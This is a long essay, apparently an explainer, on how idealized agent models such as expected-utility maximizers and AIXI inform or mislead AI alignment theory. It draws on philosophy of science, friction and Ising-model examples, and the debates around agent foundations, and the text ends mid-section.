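# Idealized Agent Models in AI Alignment: When Simplification Informs and When It Misleads

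## Ideal agents and what happens when their assumptions fail

In the philosophy of science, an idealization is a false assumption that a modeller makes on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists frictionless planes in physics and "omniscient and fully rational agents" in economics among its standard examples.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, has borrowed the idea of the rational agent. Much of the theory about dangerous AI starts from an ideal agent, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected utility, updates its beliefs perfectly and has unlimited computation. The systems that companies train are bounded agents, which make errors because their computation, memory and information are limited. A conclusion about the ideal agent may or may not hold for them.

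### Idealization, approximation and omission

Plenty of inexact statements are not idealizations. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, draws the line by asking whether a second system has come in. His example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the drag, the body's speed after time t is

$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \cdots$$

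When k is small, the first term alone is nearly right early in the fall. Using v = gt as an inexact description of the real body is an approximation. Using it to describe an imaginary body in a vacuum, and then reasoning about the real body from the imaginary one, is an idealization. The formula is the same, but the imaginary body has other properties, and some of them are very different from the real body's. For example, it speeds up forever, whereas the real body's speed levels off at g/k. Norton also gives an everyday example, in which a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how the block stacks, but not if the question is how it floats.

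The same distinction applies to AI. Reporting that a chatbot picks the better of two gambles nine times in ten describes the chatbot approximately, whereas treating it as an expected-utility maximizer introduces a second, idealized system. Every theorem about maximizers applies to that second system, including theorems that nobody has checked against the chatbot.

On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a modeller who merely omits a feature asserts nothing false about it. For example, an astronomer who tracks the positions of the planets and ignores their composition gives a true but incomplete description. (Usage varies, and some philosophers also count neglecting a relevant cause as omission.) Physicists also speak of leaving friction out, but a mechanical model lists the forces on a body, so leaving friction off the list amounts to claiming that it is zero. By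 that test, a model of an agent that doesn't mention silicon or neurons simply omits them, but a model in which the agent weighs every option without using time or computation includes a false assumption about how agents think.

### What an ideal agent assumes

The ideal agent model combines four assumptions, which an example can illustrate. A delivery robot must choose between a short route over a bridge and a long route that avoids it. The short route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed. The long route always takes 20.

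The agent has complete and consistent preferences. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent. Consistency means, among other things, that its rankings never run in a circle: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with complete preferences that meet a few such conditions acts as if it gave each outcome s a number u(s), its utility, and chose the action a with the highest expected utility:

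$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

Suppose the robot's utility is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, and it believes the bridge has a 70% chance of being open. The short route has an expected utility of −(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40) = −19 and the long route −20, so the robot heads for the bridge.

The agent also updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After evidence e, the probability of a hypothesis h becomes P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e). Suppose a traffic bulletin reports that the bridge is closed, and that such bulletins go out 80% of the time when it is closed and 10% of the time when it is open. The probability that the bridge is open drops from 70% to about 23%. The expected time over the bridge rises to about 33 minutes, so an ideal robot turns round.

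An ideal agent has unlimited computation. If thirty bridges can each be open or closed, there are more than a billion combinations, and the agent weighs all of them instantly, so it never has to decide when to stop thinking.

Finally, a clean boundary separates the agent from the world. Actions go out and observations come in. Nothing in the city can rewrite the robot's preferences, read its calculations or run a second copy of it.

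The best-known agent of this sort in AI theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. In each cycle it takes an action a and gets back an observation o and a numerical reward r, until a final cycle m. It treats every computer program as a candidate for the environment, throws out the programs whose output conflicts with its history so far, and weights the rest by simplicity. A program ℓ bits long gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In cycle k that action is

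$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_k + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would produce exactly these observations and rewards when run on a universal computer U with these actions as input. The bracket contains the total reward from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from the final cycle to the present, at each cycle averaging over what the environment might return and then taking the best action.

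AIXI fully embodies all four assumptions. Reward defines its preferences, and it carries out Bayesian updating by eliminating programs that contradict its observations. The last sum covers infinitely many programs, some of which never halt, so no real computer can evaluate it. AIXI is also defined as separate from its environment, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world.

### A block on a slope and a block on the level

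How much damage does a false assumption do? Friction is a good place to look, because the arithmetic is short.

A block of mass m slides down a slope at angle θ. Gravity pulls it along the slope with force mg sin θ and presses it against the surface with force mg cos θ. Sliding friction, in the simple law of the University of Central Florida's *Chapter 5 Further Applications of Newton’s Laws*, equals the pressing force times a coefficient μ that depends on the two materials. Subtracting friction from the pull and dividing by the mass leaves the acceleration, which the Kontinua Foundation writes as

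$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

A block on a frictionless 30-degree slope accelerates at 4.90 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.01, which is a little slipperier than a healthy human joint, it accelerates at 4.82, so the frictionless answer is off by about 1.7%.

On a flat plane without friction, a block set moving at 1 metre per second never stops. Galileo calls such motion "uniform and perpetual" in a passage of *Two New Sciences* reproduced in the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles*. With μ = 0.01, the block stops after v²/(2μg), or about 5.1 metres, in roughly ten seconds. Even with μ = 0.001, it stops after about 51 metres.

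| Sliding friction μ | Example | Acceleration on a 30° slope (m/s²) | Distance on the level from 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none exists | 4.90 | unlimited |
| 0.01 | hypothetical | 4.82 | 5.1 m |
| 0.02 | steel on ice | 4.73 | 2.6 m |
| 0.1 | waxed wood on wet snow | 4.05 | 0.51 m |
| 0.3 | wood on wood | 2.35 | 0.17 m |
| 0.7 | rubber on dry concrete | −1.04 (the block slows) | 0.07 m |

The slope and the level plane involve the same model and the same false assumption. On the slope, a small departure from the assumption changes the conclusion only a little, which is a case of graceful degradation. A small departure on the level plane causes a reversal, meaning that the conclusion changes in kind, here from never stopping to stopping.

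The formula also explains why the two cases differ. The relative error in the frictionless answer is μ/tan θ, which grows as the slope flattens. For μ = 0.01, it is 1.7% at 30 degrees, 11% at 5 degrees and 57% at 1 degree. It reaches 100% at about 0.57 degrees, where friction exactly balances the pull of gravity along the slope and a moving block keeps a constant speed. On any gentler slope, the block slows. The slope therefore also has a reversal, at μ = tan θ, which is about 0.58 for a 30-degree slope. On level ground this threshold is zero, so any friction exceeds it.

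The frictionless model can also be useful on a level plane over short periods. It predicts that the block will be at 1 metre after one second, and with μ = 0.01 the block is at 95 centimetres. The model is qualitatively wrong only about the long run, where it predicts that the block will keep sliding forever even though friction eventually stops it.

Galileo knew all this. In his dialogue the sceptic Simplicio objects that air resistance must spoil the results, and Salviati, who defends them, concedes that real horizontal motion "finally ceases". He proposes to use the theorems anyway, "with such limitations as experience will teach", and says where the limits lie. When a lead ball and an oak ball of the same size fall 150 or 200 cubits, they end less than a hundredth of that distance apart, so air resistance has little effect on ordinary projectiles. Artillery shots travel at most four miles,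 while the centre of the earth is thousands of miles away, so treating all vertical lines as parallel introduces almost no error. The path of a shot that continued to the centre of the earth would depart greatly from a parabola.

Philosophers now call this kind of check de-idealization. It involves replacing a false assumption with a more realistic one and seeing what happens to the conclusion. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, quote the philosopher John Earman's strict rule that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealization is removed. Perpetual motion fails this test, while the acceleration on the slope passes to within 1.7%. The weaker claim that less friction means a longer slide on the level plane also passes.

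Some critics reject de-idealization as a standard because nobody has a complete description of a real system to compare the model with. Luo and Chua reply that comparing it with a somewhat more realistic model is enough. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as if they had no volume and exerted no forces on one another. Johannes van der Waals added a constant to account for each. As both constants go to zero, his equation becomes the ideal law again, and the comparison shows that the ideal law is safe to use for thin, hot gases. His equation is itself crude, yet it predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid, which the ideal law does not. How realistic a model needs to be depends on its purpose. A stick figure is an adequate model of a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions.

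That is encouraging for anyone who reasons from ideal agents, since we have no complete description of a trained AI system either. But friction is an unusually easy case, because one number, μ, measures the distance from the ideal, and a physicist can increase it gradually and observe the effect. Luo and Chua grant that many models have no such parameter, because their assumptions depend on one another and modellers cannot relax them one at a time. Ideal agents look more like these models. An AI system might rank simple gambles almost perfectly, update badly on long documents and run out of computation on anything hard, and no single coefficient would measure how far it is from the ideal.

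### The dispute over realism about rationality

Alignment researchers have debated whether such reasoning can capture rationality. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo described a mindset he called "realism about rationality", which he thought lay behind much theoretical work on AI risk. He explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, and people prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as indispensable in its own field, but biologists can't write an animal's fitness as a simple function of its traits, because a full account would need to include the entire organism and its surroundings.

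A realist, in Ngo's sense, expects rationality to be like momentum. Such a person finds it natural to think that an ideal decision theory exists, that evidence determines one correct degree of belief even for a thinker with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are a serious defect even when they do no visible harm. Ngo bet against these ideas, without calling them false, because intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks is so messy. AIXI did not change his mind, because he thought calling a brute-force recipe a simple and powerful theory of intelligence was like calling physics a simple and powerful theory of biology.

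Ngo also asked how far the model of humans as consistent agents with beliefs and goals can be extrapolated. It works well enough in daily life. Applying it to a far more intelligent agent might be like using Newton's physics in place of relativity, which works well except at the edges, or like cavemen applying their instincts about motion to outer space. A friend of Ngo's held that if someone scaled Ngo's mind up enough, a contradiction in his preferences would break his thinking. Ngo thought that a much smarter agent might stay as oddly modular as a human, and that "beliefs" might remain a poor description of what went on inside it.

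Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of agency, replied that Ngo had misidentified the source of the disagreement. Demski thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, but that the case for studying it hardly depended on which it resembled. Evolutionary biologists do not abandon the concept of fitness because it lacks an equation, and biologists before Darwin had every reason to want a theory of evolution. On this view, people who worry about intelligent machines have the same reason to want a theory of agency.

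Ngo later accepted that he had put the point badly, and in 2020 he restated the core disagreement as how much people can learn from "the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence" about the systems they worry about. He again used fitness as his example. Biologists can compare the fitness of animals, but "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and he doubted that they would have discovered evolution by imagining creatures that live forever or have endless offspring. He thought perfect rationality might be an equally meaningless phrase. Demski answered that much of MIRI's work is about limits on computation. One example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He said the programme inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and tries to make it more realistic. Ngo doubted that anyone would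 make much progress by starting from an incoherent idea. Demski thought the starting point had already proved useful, since probability theory grew out of gambling games and people now use it everywhere.

Demski's reply is effective against the view that rationality is worth studying only if it has exact laws. It gives less support to a theorist who proves something about an ideal agent and then applies the result to a trained system, because that theorist needs the specific result to hold for the trained system too. Another participant in the exchange made the related point that engineers can stack one abstraction on another only when each predicts very precisely, since otherwise errors in one layer carry into the layers above. Demski agreed that a real crux was whether a theory of rationality could ever be precise enough to build on in that way.

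In 2025 Ngo said that his position had changed dramatically and that he now largely endorsed the view he had criticized, though he would have to reread his post to say how closely. He now thought researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind is some evidence for the view, but it concerns how lawlike the subject is, and even a perfectly lawlike subject can have an ideal case that misleads. For example, the frictionless model predicts that the block on the level plane keeps its momentum forever, but with μ = 0.01 it has none left after ten seconds.

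## Three justifications for idealizing, applied to ideal agents

Theorists who know that ideal agents do not exist can still have good reasons to study them, and each reason commits them to different follow-up work. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, divided idealizations into Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models kinds, according to the modeller's goal and what justifies the distortion. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, describe these three kinds and argue that biology needs a fourth.

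### Simplify now, correct later

Galilean idealization makes a problem simple enough to solve. Galileo could not make a vacuum, so he studied falling bodies in the least resistant medium he had and assumed that they would fall in much the same way in a vacuum. The justification is practical, and it lasts only until better mathematics or more computing power can handle the missing detail. The modeller should then put that detail back. On Weisberg's account, the eventual goal is a complete description of the system.

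The idea comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who argued in 1985 that idealizing is compatible with seeking the truth. One of his examples, which Luo and Chua retell, is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the nucleus as immovable and ignored relativity, although the electron moves at about 0.7% of the speed of light. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His theory explained the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, in which apparently single lines are several lines close together. At low speeds, its equations reduced to Bohr's.

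McMullin took such successes as evidence that the simple model already resembles the real structure, because otherwise adding detail back should not work. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022), a seminar handout on McMullin's paper, calls this "a cheap way out". Bohr's model of the atom gives this suspicion some support. The early corrections worked, but physicists later found discrepancies that no correction removed, and they gave the model up. We now know that electrons do not travel in definite orbits. A run of good corrections therefore suggests that a model has something right, but doesn't show that all of it is right.

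Defenders of ideal agents often rely on the Galilean justification. Many of them work in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. They point out that mechanics courses begin with frictionless surfaces and simple orbits, and that nobody concludes mechanics is useless for real machines. They also say that researchers study optimal agents mainly for tractability, since the mathematics of more realistic agents hasn't been developed yet. To support this justification, they need to show that their results converge as they relax the assumptions one after another.

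Chess had such a programme. *Unbounded analysis*, an AI Alignment Forum article that defends reasoning about unlimited computers, recalls that in 1950 Claude Shannon described a perfect chess player, which searches every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move produce a draw, but no computer could complete it. Shannon then considered stopping the search early and scoring the positions reached by counting pieces. Others added ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Search depth plays the role that the friction coefficient plays in mechanics. A programmer can increase the depth step by step, and at full depth the bounded program is Shannon's ideal player.

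The article also argues for starting with the case of unlimited computing power. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton, must contain a person. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. He didn't have the idea of searching a tree of moves. Anyone who can't say how to solve a problem with infinite computing power is confused about what the problem is, and can't solve it with less. That is a fair reason to look for the ideal solution first, but not to expect a bounded player to share the ideal player's properties. For example, a program that looks six moves ahead can walk into a trap seven moves deep.

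The assumption of a clean boundary between agent and world is much harder to correct than the assumption of unlimited computation. If the agent is separate from its environment, a short program exists that should behave superintelligently on a big enough computer. *Unbounded analysis* reports that once the agent can affect itself, for example by taking drugs or dropping an anvil on its own head, nobody has a solution even with unlimited computing power. Adding a term for "effects on the agent itself" to the formula only changes the notation unless someone can say how to calculate that term.

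### Keeping only what makes the difference

In minimalist idealization, the modeller represents the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon and says something false about the rest to mark it as irrelevant, with no plan to restore the detail later. For example, the model used to explain Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but in a thin gas the collisions don't alter the prediction. (Weisberg also includes Robert Batterman's minimal models in this category, although Rohwer and Rice doubt that they belong.) *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the test that this justification has to pass: replacing the false assumption with a correct one should hardly change the predictions.

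We can apply that test to the delivery robot from the previous section. It should take the bridge only if the chance that the bridge is open exceeds two thirds. After the traffic bulletin, an ideal robot puts that chance at 23%. A careless robot that puts it at 40%, or even 60%, also takes the other road, so perfect updating makes no difference to that decision. Before the bulletin, the ideal estimate is 70%, and a robot whose estimate is four percentage points too low takes the other road instead of the bridge. Whether the false assumption of perfect updating matters therefore has to be calculated for each case.

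An idealization can also remove the problem under study. Researchers in agent foundations have worked on how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals. Assuming that the agent can simulate the successor exactly and check what it will do removes the interesting question, which is how an agent can trust a successor whose exact actions it can't foresee. *Unbounded analysis* rejects this assumption because an agent that simulates another exactly has to be larger than it, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. According to the article, one warning sign of this kind of mistake is that the paper was too easy to write.

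Economists have long relied on the minimalist justification. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, traces it to John Stuart Mill, who in 1836 described political economy as treating a person "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth", apart from a dislike of work and a taste for present luxuries. Mill thought people's other motives were real but too weak to matter in economic life, and made no such claim about the rest of life. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximize their returns by comparing it to Galileo's vacuum. Mäki thinks the comparison obscures matters, because maximization corresponds to gravity rather than to the vacuum. Assuming a vacuum sets air pressure to zero, and the economic counterpart is setting every motive other than maximization to zero.

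The comparison between ideal agents and introductory mechanics has the same weak point. Limited memory and computation may well resemble friction, but the comparison also treats goal pursuit as the counterpart of gravity. It assumes that the real system tends to pursue a goal and that other influences merely disturb this tendency. That has to be shown separately, because correcting for limited memory and computation doesn't help if the system has no such tendency.

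### Several models, and models of what could happen

In multiple-models idealization, modellers use several models instead of searching for a single best one. The US National Weather Service uses three forecasting models that contradict one another because it found that this gives the most accurate predictions. Weisberg took the general reason for this approach from the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that modellers face trade-offs. For example, making a model more precise usually makes it less general.

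Alignment research has a trade-off of this kind. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, a forum post, concerns the worry that methods that keep today's AI in line will suddenly fail as systems become more capable. Researchers who assume only that future systems will be agents can prove little, though their results will apply widely. Assuming that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023 lets researchers learn much more, but their findings may soon be obsolete. The post recommends a middle course, which is to assume that future systems will be neural networks. It cites a theory that networks learn many separate skills, the most useful first. If that is right, a small "core of intelligence" is unlikely to appear suddenly late in training, because the network would have learned such a useful skill earlier. A commenter replied that human values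 must also survive a later change, when AI systems design successors that may not be neural networks.

On this view, the ideal agent could be one model among several, with the others covering what it gets wrong. But alignment researchers, unlike the weather service, have no daily check on which model to trust for what. Without knowing where each model applies, a theorist can pick whichever one gives the answer they expected. Looking for agreement among the models, which biologists call robustness analysis, might help, but only if the models don't share the same mistake.

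Rohwer and Rice's fourth kind, hypothetical pattern idealization, asks for less. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price used to explain why animals of the same species so often hold back in fights. Many biologists thought that restraint must have evolved for the good of the species. In the game, two animals compete for a resource worth V. Hawks fight until they win or get hurt, at a cost C greater than V. Doves put on a display and retreat if attacked. Two hawks each average (V − C)/2, two doves average V/2, and a hawk that meets a dove takes everything. If x is the share of hawks, the two strategies do equally well when

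$$x\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-x)\,V = (1-x)\,\frac{V}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{V}{C}$$

When winning the resource adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 10, a fifth of the animals are hawks and only 4% of contests are full fights, so selection on individuals can produce restraint.

The game assumes an infinite population, random pairing and asexual reproduction, among other things. Rohwer and Rice argue that correcting these assumptions would gain nothing, because the model doesn't describe any actual population. It shows how restraint could evolve without establishing how it did. AIXI can likewise show what is possible. *Unbounded analysis* calls it a watershed partly because, for the first time, people could point to misalignment in a completely specified agent. AIXI is as capable as its definition allows and maximizes only its reward signal, so great capability does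 not by itself bring good aims. That conclusion holds even if AIXI doesn't resemble any trained system, but a possibility proof can't establish how likely a trained system is to have bad aims.

### Four claims behind one false assumption

Mäki prefers to say that idealizations have different functions, and that a single idealization can have several. It is a mistake to judge one by a function it was not meant to serve. For instance, an economist may use perfect competition purely as a benchmark for studying how real markets depart from it. A critic who objects that real markets are different has misunderstood the model's purpose.

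Mäki also distinguishes the claims that a false assumption can stand in for. Suppose an economist assumes that a country has no imports or exports. The economist may mean that foreign trade is too small to matter for the question at hand (a negligibility claim), that the model applies only to countries that are closed or nearly so (applicability), that the assumption makes the mathematics easier (tractability), or that a later version will drop it (early step). Any of these claims might be true even though the country does trade. Two of the ideal agent's assumptions differ considerably when judged by these claims.

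| What the theorist might claim | Unlimited computation | Clean boundary between agent and world |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | True for a robot comparing two routes, false for chess | True for a chess program, false for an agent that can edit its own code |
| Applicability | The model covers problems small enough to solve exactly | The model covers systems whose actions can't reach their own workings |
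| Tractability | True: the theorist can skip the question of when to stop thinking | True: AIXI's formula depends on it |
| Early step | Kept in chess, through limited search | Not yet kept, since nobody could say what the next version would be |

In general, unlimited computation is assumed for tractability, as an early step in developing the model, while the clean boundary between agent and environment is best read as a limit on where the model applies. The distinction matters because tractability is about what the theorist can work with. AIXI fits on one line because it ignores everything that would make it possible to run. Convenience is a good reason to use an assumption, but it is no reason to believe the conclusions that follow from it. Supporting those conclusions requires showing that the assumption makes a negligible difference, or that they still hold in a later version of the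 model that relaxes it.

### The dispute over a bridge to real systems

Critics say that no such version has arrived. The argument intensified in August 2025, when Alex Altair (2025) explained in *Agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, why Altair's research involves theorems and no experiments. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and current AI models don't display the phenomenon Altair wants to understand. Altair thinks the field already has the information it needs but doesn't understand it. The precedent is the theory of computation. People worked out much of it on paper, and they developed a good deal of quantum computing theory before anyone had built a quantum computer.

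Nate Showell, replying to Altair, compared the field with string theory, which describes physics at energies that experiments cannot reach. Altair called this a misconception, saying that the goal is a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell answered that the method was still to reason about extreme intelligence, whatever the goal, and that the "persistent failure" to connect ideal models to real systems raised doubts about the models' relevance. Altair denied that most of the field uses this method of reasoning.

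Another commenter, Cole Wyeth, suggested a connection between AIXI and language models. AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at this from examples in the prompt, with no further training, and apparently they do. Wyeth also cited work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on a similar task made it better at predicting text. Wyeth called the connection "very loose", and it covers only prediction. A system can predict like AIXI without choosing actions like AIXI, and most conclusions about dangerous agents concern how they choose actions.

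In the longest reply to Altair, an anonymous commenter asked why anyone should wait for superintelligence when people and cheap AI models are available for testing. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the commenter saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI, which may be just as messy. Finding out how far a given system behaves like an agent at all requires data. Altair replied that working without experiments doesn't mean avoiding all contact with reality, and described constantly worrying about whether assumptions match it. But after a little over three years of work, Altair had no theory that made strong claims to check, and might not have one for a few more years.

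A commenter called aysja defended the approach on its record, listing Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. The anonymous critic replied that scientists had later tested such ideas rigorously. Both are right, and the history supports starting with pure thought and then testing the results. Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that nobody knows in advance whether agency will resemble computation or complex systems, which seems to me the harder problem. A few definitions made computation tractable, whereas researchers who study complex systems can prove some interesting results but have to observe or simulate much of the behavior.

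Defenders can also reply, as a passage in *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* does, that almost all experimental safety work has unknown relevance too. The passage adds that trying for decades to invent a flashlight that sees through walls is better than mapping the ground under the street lamps. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend research money, but it is a weak defence of any particular theorem, because doubts about the relevance of experiments don't show that the theorem is relevant.

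### How much de-idealization to ask for

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand a way to get from an idealized model back to the real system. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists rarely start with the full detail of the world and remove it, so there are no steps to reverse. Angela Potochnik holds that many idealizations are permanent and that scientists put little effort into removing them or controlling their influence. If they are right, a theorist of ideal agents might reply that nobody demands this of other sciences.

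Luo and Chua still want idealizations checked, even if only against a somewhat more realistic model. When a model has a suitable parameter, such as one of van der Waals's constants, the modeller can vary it. When it has none, the modeller can look for the same feature in a different, more realistic family of models, or track how predictions compare with measurements as the model develops. Luo and Chua don't mind if a stricter reader wouldn't call all of this de-idealization, as long as it gives real grounds for relying on a model.

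Black holes illustrate the comparison between families. The early solutions of Einstein's equations assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry assumption produced the singularities. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur without it, given certain other conditions. One condition was that "trapped surfaces" exist, regions from which light can't spread outwards, and nobody knew whether these could form. Mathematicians later showed that they form from a broad range of starting points. At each stage, the doubt moved to an assumption that was easier to believe than the last.

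Theorists of agency can likewise check whether a result about maximizers is an artifact of perfect maximization by looking for it in a model that does not assume maximization. The physicists had an advantage because they agreed on the equations and on which models were closer to real stars. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether the next model should be a slightly worse maximizer or a neural network with no explicit goal.

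Measurement may therefore be the more useful check. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit rotates, and the error made people doubt the law of gravity. Alexis Clairaut closed most of the gap by carrying the calculation one step further. Physicists long treated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, as a curiosity. In the 1960s they compared it with measurements of gases near the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. One number describing how pressure changes there was about 4.2 in experiments. Older theories gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.2, which was only slightly closer, but the agreement improved as both the calculations and the experiments did.

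Luo and Chua emphasize that trend. A single successful prediction, with no later refinement, gives an idealized model little support, so by this standard Wyeth's observation about language models is a start. To build a stronger case, researchers would compare an ideal agent's predicted choices with those of real systems on many tasks, then add limits on memory and computation to the model and check whether the errors shrink. If the errors stayed the same or grew, that would count against these corrections and perhaps against the ideal agent too.

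## Minimal models and the claim that details do not matter

A gas contains no grid and no magnets, so the Ising model's fit with measurements of gases needs explaining. The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks the way to explain it is to show that most details of a gas or a magnet have no effect on the measured behavior. If someone could show the same for agents, theorists could use AIXI to draw conclusions about a trained network without claiming that the two are much alike.

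### Why a fluid behaves like a magnet

Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising proposed the model in the early 1920s. Each site of a grid holds a spin σ, which is +1 for up or −1 for down. An arrangement of spins has the energy

$$H = -J\sum_{\text{neighbours}} \sigma_i\sigma_j \; - \; B\sum_i \sigma_i$$

where J is the strength of the coupling between neighbours and B is an outside magnetic field. Two neighbours that agree lower the energy by J and two that disagree raise it by J, so spins tend to line up, while heat scrambles them. On a grid of two or three dimensions with no outside field, there is a critical temperature. Above it, ups and downs balance. Below it one direction wins, and the grid as a whole becomes magnetic.

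Water also has a critical temperature, 647 kelvin. Below it, liquid and vapour can exist side by side at different densities, and above it there is only one kind of fluid. As Batterman (2017) explains in *Universality and RG Explanations*, the difference in density Ψ and the magnetization M vanish in the same way as the temperature T rises to its critical value:

$$\Psi \propto \varepsilon^{\beta}, \qquad M \propto \varepsilon^{\beta}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{T_c - T}{T_c}$$

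The number β, called a critical exponent, is about 0.33 for ordinary fluids and for magnets whose spins point along a single axis. Bringing any of these materials ten times closer to its critical temperature therefore cuts Ψ or M by a factor of about 2.1. Rescaled measurements of water, xenon, carbon dioxide and two forms of helium near their critical points all fell on a single curve (Physics Today, 1977).

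Water and carbon dioxide share a critical exponent, an example of what physicists call universality. Universality covers less than its name suggests, because it does not extend to critical temperatures. Carbon dioxide's is 304 kelvin, less than half of water's, and finding that number requires knowing about carbon dioxide.

### How coarse-graining removes details

The renormalization group is a method for describing a system at larger and larger scales. A physicist replaces each small block of spins with a single spin, works out how strongly the new spins must interact to give the same large-scale behavior, and repeats the procedure.

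A single line of spins is the easiest case. Let t be the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only by chance. With no outside field, a spin affects another two places away only through the spin between them, so their correlation is the product of the two neighbour correlations. Suppose t is 0.6 everywhere in one chain and alternates between 0.9 and 0.4 in another. If we drop every second spin from both, the remaining neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the first chain and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 in the second. The chains are now identical, and the alternating pattern has disappeared.

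Further rounds give 0.13, then 0.017, and so on towards zero. Zero is a fixed point, where zooming out no longer changes anything. Every such chain above absolute zero ends up there, which is why a one-dimensional Ising magnet never magnetizes by itself.

Grids of two or three dimensions have another fixed point, which a system approaches only if it starts exactly at its critical temperature. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, sets out what happens nearby. If each round enlarges the scale by a factor b, a small departure u from the fixed point becomes

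$$u' = b^{\,y}\,u$$

When y is negative, the departure shrinks, and physicists call it irrelevant. For example, with b = 2 and y = −1, only 1/32 of it remains after five rounds. When y is positive, the departure grows and is relevant. For the Ising model, the relevant departures are the distance from the critical temperature, with exponent y_t, and the outside field, with exponent y_h. Together with the number of dimensions d they determine β:

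$$\beta = \frac{d - y_h}{y_t}$$

In two dimensions y_h is 15/8 and y_t is 1, so β is 1/8. In three dimensions they are about 2.48 and 1.59, so β is about 0.33. The formula doesn't include the spacing of the atoms or the exact forces between them, so two materials that flow to the same fixed point have the same β even if they differ in these details.

This also shows which details matter. The physicist Leo Kadanoff imagined gradually adding coupling between second neighbours, which shifts the critical temperature but does not change the exponents. Moving from three dimensions to two does change them, and so does letting the spins point in any direction. Sorting materials by their measured exponents alone can misclassify them. Batterman, using figures from 1971, puts superfluid helium (0.359) in the same class as ordinary fluids (0.35). Physicists usually put it in a different class, because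 describing its order takes two numbers at each point instead of one.

### Lange's objection

Batterman and Rice (2014) built a general account on such cases in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a highly unrealistic model can explain real behavior because of a demonstration that the details separating it from real systems are irrelevant, not because it shares features with those systems. Weisberg's minimalist idealization, by contrast, requires a model to be right about the causes that matter.

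Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of a fluid in which point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid in one of six directions. When particles meet at a node with zero total momentum, they turn by 60 degrees. Real fluids don't work this way, but averaging over many particles reproduces the parabolic profile of water flowing through a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. Batterman and Rice attribute the match to coarse-graining, which removes the grid and the collision rule and leaves a few features that the flow does depend on, such as the conservation of momentum.

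The philosopher Marc Lange made three objections in 2015, which *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* describes and tries to answer. First, he argued that if the grid model explains the fluid because both belong to the same class, the fluid should equally explain the grid model, but scientists don't use the fluid that way. Second, flowing to the same fixed point looks like a shared feature, so Batterman and Rice seem to rely on what they had rejected. Third, an explanation that cites a symmetry isn't incomplete just because it doesn't explain why the symmetry holds.

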